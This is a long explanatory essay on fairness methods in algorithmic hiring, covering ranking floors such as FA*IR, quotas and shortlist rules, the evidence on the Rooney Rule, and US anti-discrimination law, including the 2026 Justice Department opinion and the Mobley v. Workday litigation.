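Some floors intervene only when a ranking has too few members of a group for chance to explain. FA*IR, introduced by Meike Zehlike and colleagues in 2017, checks every prefix of a ranking (the top one, the top two and so on). It compares the number of people from the protected group with the number expected if the flip of a biased coin had decided each person's group. If the group makes up a share p of the pool, the chance that the first j positions contain none of its members is (1 − p)^j.

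The coin model gives the small group the same chance at every position, but each pick from a real pool changes who is left. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the coin with draws from the actual pool, using the hypergeometric distribution from Fisher's exact test. Each time someone from the large group takes a position, the next one becomes more likely to go to someone from the small group. A long run without anyone from the small group is then less likely to occur by chance than under the coin model, so the test is stricter.

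When a prefix fails, both methods repair the ranking in the same way:

1. Start at the top and count the protected group's members so far.
2. At each position, find the smallest count that would pass the test.
3. If the actual count is lower, move the group's next-highest member up to this position and shift the people in between down by one.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

The order within each group never changes, and nobody moves further than the test requires.

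In the running example, with a 10% significance level and no correction for multiple tests, the floors begin here:

| Members of the small group required | Position, FA*IR | Position, hyperFA*IR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 38 | 32 |
| At least two | 64 | 51 |

Neither method requires anyone from the small group among the first ten. A random draw would leave the group out of the first ten 52% of the time, so hyperFA*IR would require a member there only if its false-alarm rate were set to at least 52%. At the usual rate of 10%, it would require one only if the group made up at least 20 of the 100 applicants.

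Correcting for multiple tests across the prefixes sets a stricter significance level and moves the floors further down the ranking. FA*IR calculates this level from the binomial distribution. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues shuffle the pool many times, record the smallest p-value in each shuffled ranking and choose the level that only 10% of the shuffles would fail. For a pool of 100 with 30 protected members, the level for each test is 1.59%. At that level, the first floor for a group of six would come at position 49 under the finite-pool model and position 67 under the coin-flip model.

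Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried both models on three cohorts of students at an elite university, ranked by grades:

| Cohort | Representation in the ranking | Score with the finite pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% from low-income backgrounds | Too few near the top | 4.1% | Both models flag it |
| 32% from low-income backgrounds | Roughly proportional | Above 70% | Neither flags it |
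| Women as the protected group | Too many near the top | 1.7% | Only the finite-pool model flags it |

The score is the share of random rankings that are at least as extreme. In the last cohort, every woman ranked in about the top 70%, so the bottom of the list was entirely male. The coin model didn't detect this because it doesn't account for which candidates are left. The cohorts show that the finite-pool model is stricter, especially towards the end of a list, but none contained a very small group.

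A statistical floor can aim above proportional representation. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues do this by giving each protected applicant a weight ω in the random draw:

ω = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 − p)/p,

where ρ is the target share for the first position. In the running example, ω has to be about 4 before the uncorrected test demands one of the first ten places, which corresponds to a target of 20%. At that point the employer is no longer testing for proportional treatment, and it might as well reserve a place openly.

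### Rounding, lotteries and running totals

A fixed floor has the opposite fault. Rounding the proportional share of 0.6 up guarantees the small group a place in every selection round, while rounding it down guarantees none. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives one place to a group of six but never gives one to a group of four. If there are five groups of six, rounding up reserves half the places for 30% of the applicants.

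Over many rounds, the employer can do better by drawing lots to reserve a place in 60% of rounds. Or it can keep a running total, adding 0.6 each round and reserving a place only when the group's hires so far are below that total rounded down. A third option is a floor on the average, which requires only that the group's expected number of places be at least 0.6.

The choice matters because a floor adds to whatever the group wins on its own. The table gives the group's average number of places over ten rounds, first if the scores are fair and then if they always exclude the group:

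| Rule | Fair scores | Scores that always exclude the group |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 6.0 | 0 |
| FA*IR or hyperFA*IR at 10% | 6.0 | 0 |
| One reserved place every round | 11.2 | 10 |
| One reserved place in 60% of rounds, by lot | 9.1 | 6 |
| Running total | 7.2 | 6 |
| Floor of 0.6 on average | 6.0 | 6 |

When the scores are fair, a fixed floor gives the group nearly twice its proportional share, because it adds places in rounds where the group does badly but removes none in rounds where it does well. The lottery has the same fault to a lesser degree. A floor on the average looks best, but the employer has to know in advance how many places the group would win without help, and it has only 40 past hires to judge by. The running total doesn't require this knowledge because it responds to the places the group actually gets.

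A lottery has the advantage of giving everyone from the group who applies the same chance of benefiting, whatever the year. Under a running total, a strong applicant may miss out because someone from the group did well in the previous round. The running total is also predictable, so a manager who dislikes it could schedule the most desirable jobs for rounds in which no place is due. An employer that hires only once still has to choose between reserving one place and reserving none.

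### Floors in a costly search

Interviews cost money, so many employers assess candidates one at a time and stop when further searching isn't worthwhile. Aminian and colleagues worked out how the best way to search changes when employers must, on average, meet a minimum level of representation for a group.

Without a floor, the employer gives each candidate an index σ, which solves

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = cost of the interview,

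where v is the candidate's uncertain value. The index is the value of a fallback at which an interview would only just be worth its cost. The employer interviews people in order of their indices and stops when it has k candidates who are all better than the highest index left.

To meet a floor on hires from the small group, an employer only needs to add a flat bonus for each member and make a matching deduction for everyone else. The bonus raises each member's index by the same amount, so the order within the group stays the same. To meet a floor on interviews, the employer has to act as if interviewing members of the group cost less, which can change that order.

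Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and candidate B a 90% chance of being worth 9.4, and each is otherwise worth nothing. If an interview costs 1, B has the higher index (8.3 against 8.0). If the employer treats the cost as 0.5, A has the higher index (9.0 against 8.8). Cheaper interviews favour riskier candidates, so requiring a minimum number of interviews can bring in candidates who are less likely to get the job. Aminian and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to interviews with high-quality candidates, which would discourage token interviews.

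They simulated searches to fill up to 20 places from 60 candidates, 30 from each group. True merit had the same distribution in both groups, but interviews showed only a fraction of it for one group. When that fraction was 70% and there were 20 places, an unconstrained employer chose about ten more people from the favoured group than from the other. Requiring equal numbers on average reduced apparent merit by less than 6%. The requirement increased the true merit of the selection at every level of bias they tried.

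The result changed when Aminian and colleagues raised interview costs from between 3 and 6 to between 25 and 35, with the average candidate worth about 36. If interviews showed 30% or less of the underrated group's merit, the constrained employer left places empty. It could meet the requirement by hiring fewer people from the favoured group, which looked cheaper than interviewing and hiring people who seemed weak. Total merit fell sharply, and the underrated group gained little from the unfilled places.

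An employer can meet any floor defined as a share of hires by making fewer hires overall. With reliability-adjusted scores, the small group in the running example won an average of 0.33 places per round. An employer required to give the group 6% of all hires could comply by making only 5.5 hires per round instead of ten. Defining the floor as a number of places, or combining it with a duty to fill every post, prevents this.

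Aminian and colleagues also tried lower quotas, which reduced the loss in apparent merit when the bias was severe. The quota that gave the highest true merit was close to the group's share of the pool. Their groups were equal in size, so selecting equal numbers from each also meant selecting at equal rates. In the running example, a rule of equal numbers would give five of the ten places to the small group's six applicants, so an employer that uses the method should set the quota near the group's share, 6%.

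### Changing the weights to meet several floors

How well a reserved hire can be expected to perform depends on how accurately the employer ranks candidates within the group. In the earlier example, the shared model relied on a timed test that did not predict performance in the small group. The highest scorer among the six would have an expected performance of about 0, no better than a random member, while the person they displaced would have 0.63. If the employer chose the reserved hire by work sample instead, that hire's expected performance would also be about 0.63, so reserving the place would sacrifice almost no expected performance.

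An employer might therefore prefer to change the scoring weights for everyone until the top k candidates meet its group minimums. In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, Cai (2026) studied how to find weights that do this for several groups at once and stay close to the original weights. In one example, an admissions officer who weights grades and test scores equally changes the weights to 54% and 46% to meet a minimum for women.

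Even checking whether a given set of weights meets the floors can be hard, because applicants may tie at the cut-off. The employer then has to choose among them so that every group gets enough places, and one person can count towards several groups. Cai proved that this problem is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof links it to the problem of covering a set of items with as few subsets as possible.

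This is rarely an obstacle in hiring. People who belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable when meeting the floors, so with three groups there are at most eight types of applicant. Cai showed that when there are few groups and the list is short, the check's running time grows only in proportion to the number of applicants.

A more practical problem is that suitable weights may not exist. Cai tested the method on records of 7,214 criminal defendants, with upper and lower limits on the shares of Black people, men and Black men in the top 50. Of 50 random sets of weights, 45 broke at least one limit. The search was then allowed to change each weight by a set amount:

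| Largest change allowed in each weight | Cases repaired | Average loss of total score in repaired cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2 of 45 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 7 of 45 | 0.08% |
| 0.075 | 16 of 45 | 2.5% |

Small changes to the weights usually didn't work, though they caused little loss when they did. All three groups were large, the smallest making up 42% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would succeed for a group of six. The search also counts only how many people from each group reach the top k, and it measures the loss with the original weights. If those weights are wrong for the small group, the new weights may meet the floor and still select the wrong members.

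### Quotas and people who belong to several groups

A quota on one attribute can harm people disadvantaged on another. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2021) show this in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of the most under-represented groups*, using a model in which everyone has a colour, green or orange, and a shape, star or circle. True merit has the same distribution in every subgroup. Most green applicants are stars. Evaluators overrate green applicants by 0.5 standard deviations and underrate stars by 1.5.

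Green applicants therefore look disadvantaged as a group, although being green helps. Suppose an employer selects the top 20% and then introduces a quota that gives each colour half the places:

| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Error in perceived merit | Selected without a quota | Selected with a colour quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | +0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 0 | 31% | 25% |
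| Green stars | 40% | −1.0 | 7% | 10% |
| Orange stars | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota helps both green stars, who are badly underrated, and the most overrated subgroup. Orange stars' already tiny chance of selection falls by a third, because they now compete with orange circles for fewer places. An employer that recorded only colour would see equal selection rates and conclude that the problem was solved. If evaluators penalised only shape and the penalty was large enough, a colour quota could also lower the true merit of the people selected. Smirnov and colleagues compare this to a firm that penalises behaviour associated with women and responds with a quota for women in general.

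The result is about the most under-represented subgroup, which may not be the smallest, and it depends on how the attributes and biases are related. Smirnov and colleagues also cite evidence from elections that quotas for ethnic minorities raised the representation of minority women but could lower that of majority women, who were already under-represented.

A separate floor for each combination of attributes could remedy this, but it would make the rounding problem worse. If two of the six applicants from the small group are women, their proportional share is 0.2 places per round, so a running total would reserve a place for them once every five rounds. The employer would also struggle to tell whether a broader quota was hurting these women. Detecting a fall in their selection rate from 10% to 5% would require about 240 applicants, which at two per round would take 120 rounds.

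## Whether a more diverse shortlist changes who is hired

In many firms, an algorithm fills the shortlist and a manager chooses whom to hire. Setting a minimum for minority candidates on the shortlist therefore changes who is hired only if the manager sometimes prefers the candidates it adds. That depends largely on how closely the manager's criteria match the algorithm's.

### When the manager's ratings match the scores

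Suppose the ten places in the running example are interviews for a single job, and the employer reserves one of them for the small group. The groups don't differ in merit, in the algorithm's scores or in the manager's ratings. Without the reserved place, the small group's six applicants together have a 6% chance of getting the job.

If the manager's ratings match the scores exactly, the reserved place doesn't change this. It matters only in rounds where all six rank below the top ten, and in those rounds the manager prefers each of the other nine finalists. If ratings and scores are unrelated, every finalist has a 10% chance. The floor gives the group 1.12 finalists on average, so its chance nearly doubles. The middle two rows are approximate:

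| Correlation between scores and ratings | Group's chance of the job with one reserved interview |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.43 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 6% |

A reserved interview helps the group more if the algorithm underrates the group and the manager doesn't. Suppose the algorithm scores all six members of the group so low that none reaches the shortlist, but still ranks them correctly among themselves. The reserved interview then raises the chance that one of them is hired from zero to 10% if the manager's ratings and the algorithm's scores are otherwise unrelated, and to 6% if they otherwise match. If the manager underrates the group in the same way and agrees with the algorithm about everything else, the chance stays at zero.

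An employer can track what happens to the finalists the floor adds, but evidence builds up slowly. If each has a 10% chance of getting the job, 29 in a row would have to be turned down before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

### Equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis analyse a stronger policy that requires the algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Because fewer women apply, the algorithm must use a lower cutoff score for them. The women on the shortlist therefore have lower average scores than the men, and a manager whose ratings resemble the scores will hire fewer women than men, even without any bias.

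The data cover 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict who passed screening and another to predict whom the hiring manager advanced after a first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. They then simulated the policy for jobs where women were a minority of applicants:

| Type of job | Correlation | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the first interview |
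|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |

The paper attributes differences between jobs mainly to the correlation, and a regression across 254 jobs supports this. But finance and legal jobs had nearly the same result despite quite different correlations, and they had the same share of women applicants. Engineering probably did worse mostly because fewer women applied, so the algorithm had to go further down the list.

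The proposed alternative is a complementary shortlist, which still has equal numbers of men and women but is chosen so that the manager's predicted ratings of the two groups are as similar as possible. In simulations, this led to more women being hired than the other six methods compared, with little loss of quality. An algorithm that judges candidates less like the manager does can also improve hiring in general, because repeating the manager's judgment adds little information.

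No firm tried any of these shortlists in the study, and the quality scores were partly synthetic. The model of the managers' decisions was also weak, ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one only 68% of the time. It used only résumés and job details, whereas real managers also learn from interviews. The true correlation may therefore be lower, and equal shortlists more effective, than in the simulation. However, Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that managers might react to the policy by thinking less of the women it adds to the shortlist.

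The mechanism applies to a group of any size, but in the running example, a shortlist with equal numbers from each group would include five of the minority group's six applicants, almost regardless of their scores. At a correlation of 0.43, the chance that one of those five gets a single available job would be roughly one in five. This is far below the group's half of the shortlist but more than three times its share of applicants. A complementary shortlist would be hard to build because the employer would have only six minority applicants to choose from and very few past interviews from which to predict the manager's ratings.

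### Changing the order of a list

Some fair-ranking methods move members of a group up a list that the employer sees in full. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how this affects hiring choices with 1,079 online participants acting as employers. Each participant saw three lists, each with seven men and three women who had real work records from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. They picked four people from each list, in order of preference, for shopping, event staffing or help with moving house. The lists followed TaskRabbit's own ranking, a random order or a fair ranking that put the women second, fourth and sixth.

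The fair ranking raised women's share of first choices from 16% to 28%, averaged over the three jobs. Its effect on all four choices was smaller and depended on the candidates:

| Women's records compared with men's | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer completed tasks | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Better overall | 46% | 47% | 47% |
| Similar | 18% | 20% | 24% |

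The fair ranking helped most when the women had similar records to the men but TaskRabbit had ranked them at the bottom. It made little difference when the women had better records, because participants already chose them often. These comparisons between lists were exploratory. Listing candidates in random order produced more than half of the overall gain, so a large part of the benefit came from not listing the women last.

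Participants were also less likely to choose a woman for moving work than for event staffing, even after Sühr and colleagues accounted for candidates' records and rank. The fair ranking raised women's share of the four choices for moving work from 23% to 29%, still below the 32% to 33% for the other two jobs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, making men the minority, men did best in moving work.

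Three of the ten candidates were women, which is close to the number in a small group but is still 30% of the list. All ten were visible in every version, so the experiment shows the effect of a better position on the list, not the effect of getting onto it. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary company and received the same small bonus whatever they chose.

### What LinkedIn measured

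LinkedIn has used the same ranking method on a much larger scale. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a three-week trial in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn's recruiting tool. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw the ordinary ranking, while the rest saw one in which each gender's share of the candidates near the top matched its share of everyone who met the search criteria.

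With LinkedIn's new ranking, the proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies did not change significantly. LinkedIn took this as evidence that the ranking didn't harm its customers and released it to all users worldwide.

The published results don't break down messages by the recipient's gender, so the totals would look the same whether recruiters contacted more women or skipped over them. The results also don't cover interviews or hires. The trial is good evidence that representative rankings need not deter recruiters, but it doesn't show whether women gained anything.

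The trial concerned only gender, and Geyik and colleagues don't report results for searches with very few women. The method guarantees each group its share of the first k positions, rounded down. A group with 6% of qualified candidates is not guaranteed a place until k reaches 17, so a recruiter who reads only the top ten might see none of its members.

### Learning from the people a rule brings in

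Managers may also change their minds about a group after seeing how its members perform. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*. In each of 25 rounds, 76 online participants chose ten of 100 coloured tiles, half of them blue and half red. Participants saw an estimate of each tile's value before choosing, but their bonus depended on the true values. The estimates for blue tiles averaged only two thirds of the true value. After each round, participants saw the true values of the tiles they had chosen. About half the participants had to pick at least one blue tile every round.

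Over the last 15 rounds, participants under the rule chose an average of 4.0 blue tiles and the others chose 2.5. Someone who had fully corrected for the bias would have chosen about five. Participants under the rule earned only slightly less than the others, at 87% of the value of the best strategy compared with 89%.

It is less clear that the rule taught people anything. Excluding the one compulsory tile, the comparison is 3.0 against 2.5. Celis and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test treats every round as independent, although each participant contributed 15. The difference is no longer significant in their appendix, where they use a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person. The participants also had to overcome only a misleading number on a screen, not a prejudice of their own, and they received exact feedback that few managers get.

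In this experiment, the group treated as the minority made up half the pool. If only six of 100 tiles were blue, a participant who had learned to correct perfectly for the bias would choose an average of 0.6 blue tiles per round, which is less than a rule requiring one would produce. Learning could still improve which of the six they picked, but it would rarely lead them to pick more than the rule required.

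### Head coaches in the National Football League

The longest record of the Rooney Rule in real hiring comes from American football, where it has applied to head coaches since 2003. According to Andscape, the average number of head coaches of colour rose from 2.23 per season before the rule to 3.76 afterwards. That is an increase of one or two coaches in a league of 32 teams, and attitudes may have been changing anyway.

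To allow for this, *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring* (DuBois, 2016) compared NFL head coaches with two groups outside the rule: college head coaches and the league's coordinators, the senior assistants who run a team's offence or defence. After the rule, a minority candidate became 19–21% more likely to fill a head coaching vacancy, according to Oxford University Press's summary, *"Soft" affirmative action in the National Football League* (2016).

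*Moving on Up* (Solow, Solow and Walker, 2010) instead followed individual coordinators from 1970 to 2009 and accounted for their age, experience and results. It found no significant racial difference in promotion to head coach, and no evidence that the rule had changed anything. But its estimates are very imprecise. Minority coordinators were an estimated 1.5 percentage points less likely to be promoted before the rule and 3.1 points more likely afterwards. Given the standard errors, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. *Race and Coaching Hierarchy* (Farnell, Berri and colleagues, 2021), which had eleven more seasons of data, found that Black coordinators had become marginally more likely to be promoted since 2003.

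These studies conflict partly because they address different questions. DuBois asked who fills vacancies, while Solow and colleagues asked whether a coordinator's race affects his chances. More minority coordinators would raise the share of vacancies filled by minority candidates without changing how race affects each coordinator's chances. A small positive effect seems more likely than none, but the data can't establish its size.

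The larger barrier may come before teams interview for head coach. Research at Georgetown's McDonough School of Business on more than 1,200 coaches found that white assistants were twice as likely as minority assistants to become coordinators, the job from which most new head coaches come. GW School of Business reports that racial disparities existed before and after the interview rule. Requiring a minimum number of minority interviews for head coach doesn't help people who never reach the level from which teams recruit.

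Football is the closest of these cases to a pool with few minority candidates, since only 12 of the 67 coordinators in 2009 were from minority groups. It also resembles the bottom row of the first table, because a team picks both its finalists and its coach. Solow and colleagues point out that a team can comply with the rule by interviewing someone it does not intend to hire.

Coaches still make that complaint. More than 20 spoke to ESPN about the problems they face for *'I don't want to be the Rooney'* (Rhim, Kahler and Reid, July 2026), and coaches call the rule rigged against them. The NFL has added requirements for coordinator jobs and offers extra draft picks as an incentive, according to VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026). Ten teams changed head coach before the 2026 season, which equalled the record, according to Naharnet's *A league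 filled with new bosses* (2026). Yet Herring (2026), in *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026*, counts only three Black head coaches, compared with two just before the rule began and seven at the peak.

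## Which of these methods the law allows

The Rooney Rule works only if a team considers candidates' race when it decides whom to interview. Most methods that help a small group also require the employer to consider group membership, because it can't apply a separate model, a group-based correction or a reserved place without knowing who belongs to the group. This requirement is their main legal weakness in the United States. European law gives employers more freedom to use some preferences but makes it harder for them to hold the data they need for this.

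### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers with at least 15 employees. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Accurate statistics about a group are not a defence. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan, even though women live longer on average. The same reasoning rules out reliability-adjusted scores if the employer sets the adjustment by race or sex. These scores are more accurate on average, but they lower a strong applicant's score because of her race or sex.

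Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, in which a practice that ignores group membership still disadvantages a group without sufficient business reason. The Supreme Court first read this into the Act in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would narrow this kind of liability, describes how a case proceeds:

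1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that has less impact and also meets its legitimate needs.

Disparate impact concerns selection rates, so it doesn't cover every failure of a model. The shared model that relied on a timed test chose about the right number of people from the small group but the wrong individuals, so the group's members have no disparate impact claim. If the group also scored lower on the test, they might have one. The employer would answer that the test predicts performance for 98% of its past hires. The applicants might propose weighting the test and the work sample equally, but that raised the average error from 1.01 to 1.125, so a court could easily find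 it inadequate. A new measure that predicts well for both groups would be a stronger proposal.

An employer also can't make up for a biased first stage with extra hires later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates, but the Court allowed the Black candidates who had failed the exam to sue.

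### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress used this provision to stop the government from converting aptitude scores into within-group percentiles, but it applies to every employer. It has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy or correct a known bias.

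The section doesn't define "test". Scored games and questionnaires seem clearly covered, but a model that scores résumés is harder to classify, and an employer could argue that it isn't a test. An employer could also argue that a model fitted separately for each group produces its own score and adjusts nothing. I doubt either argument would help much. Two applicants with identical qualifications would still get different scores because of their race, which is disparate treatment with or without the ban.

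Score banding may be legal if the bands are the same for everyone. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted it as a way to ignore meaningless differences in scores. Preferring one group within a band needs a separate legal justification.

### The methods one by one

For groups defined by the characteristics in Title VII, the position is roughly this:

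| Method | Position today | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking within groups | Unlawful for test scores | Whether a résumé score is a test |
| Separate model or partial pooling by group | Almost certainly unlawful for scoring applicants | Whether a résumé score is a test |
| Exploration bonus tied to group | Almost certainly unlawful | Whether a remedial plan could include one |
| Quota on hires | Unlawful outside a narrow exception | Whether the exception survives |
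| Floor on a shortlist | Risky, especially if interviews are limited | Whether a lost interview is enough harm |
| Model changed for everyone, with no group label when scoring | Lawful if changed in advance to predict better | Whether wanting to raise a group's share makes it discrimination |

In the running example, partial pooling added 0.18 to the score of every applicant from the small group, which is very close to what the 1991 Act prohibits. The employer can still use group records to study its model's errors. It can also pool by office or type of job, as long as the category isn't a stand-in for race. Since January 2026, Illinois has explicitly barred employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race.

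An employer that tries to measure applicants better could also end up treating them differently because of their group, for example by giving four work samples only to the six applicants from the small group. It can avoid this by giving the work samples to everyone whose score is close to the cut-off.

An exploration bonus tied to race adds points because of race, no matter how much the employer would learn. The version that Li and colleagues tested without race, ethnicity or gender is much safer legally, and it still gave Black and Hispanic applicants a larger share of interviews than the recruiters did. But hiding those characteristics also lowered White applicants' share, and the Office of Legal Counsel says majority groups can bring disparate-impact claims too.

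The Supreme Court has not ruled on a Rooney Rule, which sets a minimum number of minority candidates on a shortlist. Such a rule doesn't decide who gets the job, but if it reserves one of ten interviews by race, someone else loses an interview because of race. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a job transfer, the Court required the employee to show only "some harm", and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stated in 2025 guidance that Title VII covers selection for interviews. A longer shortlist for everyone avoids this problem. With fair scores, interviewing 20 of the 100 applicants instead of ten raises the chance of including at least one person from the small group from 48% to 75%.

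Quotas on hires are lawful, if at all, only as part of a temporary plan to correct an obvious imbalance. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed an employer to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 5 of the plant's 273 skilled jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a county agency to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, when women held none of the agency's 238 skilled jobs.

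The imbalance in the running example's past hiring may not be enough for the employer to qualify. If the small group had always supplied 6% of equally qualified applicants, it should have had about 120 of the 2,000 past hires instead of 40, a gap of more than seven standard deviations. But the Office of Legal Counsel reads later decisions as allowing race-based measures only to remedy specific instances of past discrimination, which a statistical gap alone doesn't prove. It also mentions, without relying on it, the argument that recent decisions have fatally undercut *Weber*. The Court has not overruled either case, but an employer that relied on them now would be taking a considerable risk. A public employer would also have to satisfy the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee.

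### Changing the model for everyone

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) explains much of what an employer may do without using group labels to score applicants. New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, found that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion, and threw out the results. The Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" to believe that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

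On this reasoning, an employer can defend adding work samples or retraining a model to predict better for groups it fits badly, if it does so before scoring applicants. The defense is less certain for duplicating the records of successful minority applicants, as Hickman and colleagues did. The finished model doesn't use anyone's group as an input, but the employer has changed the training data by race to change selection rates. Cai's method looks riskier still if the employer applies it to the current applicants, because changing the weights until enough members of each group reach the top of the list is close to what New Haven did.

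The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, regarding even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. This is not settled law, as the Office relies partly on a dissent by Justice Alito in a case that the Supreme Court declined to hear. The position is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, because an employer can hardly look for an alternative with less impact without comparing groups.

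State law can make such comparisons more valuable. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a discrimination claim. Employers there must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would preserve rejected candidates' applications.

### Disability and age

An employer has more freedom if the small group consists of disabled people or older workers. The 1991 ban on score adjustment does not mention disability or age. The Americans with Disabilities Act excludes claims of discrimination for not being disabled, and in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that federal age law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. Federal law therefore does not prevent employers from reserving interviews for either group.

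The disability law also covers selection criteria that screen out an individual, so one applicant can bring a claim without statistics about a group. The practical obstacle is that an employer generally may not ask about disability before making an offer, except to invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily for affirmative action.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines, including the ones behind the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. It argued that employers who may be liable for unequal results will protect themselves by making decisions based on race. It also argued that the government, which may not discriminate by race itself, may not pressure employers to do so.

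The office concluded that disparate-impact law is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account. The Justice Department presented the opinion as allowing businesses "to hire based on performance".

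The office also rejected the Guidelines' requirements for validation studies, which list 34 essential items for a study comparing scores with job performance. An employer with only 40 records from a small group would struggle to produce a convincing study of that group. Under the office's reading, the employer wouldn't need one, so it would have less reason to check whether its scores predict those workers' performance.

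The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Title VII is unchanged, no court had considered the office's new reading when the firm wrote, and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. The opinion also does not change state law or address disparate impact under federal age discrimination law. Employers can expect disparate-impact enforcement by the EEOC to stop, at least for now. The agency's June 2026 plan gives priority to intentional discrimination.

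There are good reasons to doubt that courts will adopt the whole opinion. *Griggs* imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, although the office replies that the circumstances still suggested a serious risk of such intent. The 1991 Act also states that Congress wanted to restore the meaning that "business necessity" had in *Griggs* and other cases before 1989, and it is strange to read "necessity" as "convenient". The concern about quotas has firmer support, since the Supreme Court expressed it in 2015 when it accepted disparate-impact claims under housing law.

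Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, criticised the new enforcement plan, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases. States had begun to respond before the opinion appeared. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025, citing the presidential order that had begun the federal retreat. The civil rights division of New Jersey's attorney general's office issued the state's rules and can pursue cases the EEOC won't. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised disparate-impact claims.

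### *Mobley v. Workday* and vendors' liability

Private applicants are now suing a vendor under disparate-impact law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time, according to the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The court dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

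Workday argues that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if those employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. The plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from California was enough to connect the claims to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere.

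The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025, it provisionally approved an age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked it to certify wider classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people, and that applicants report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

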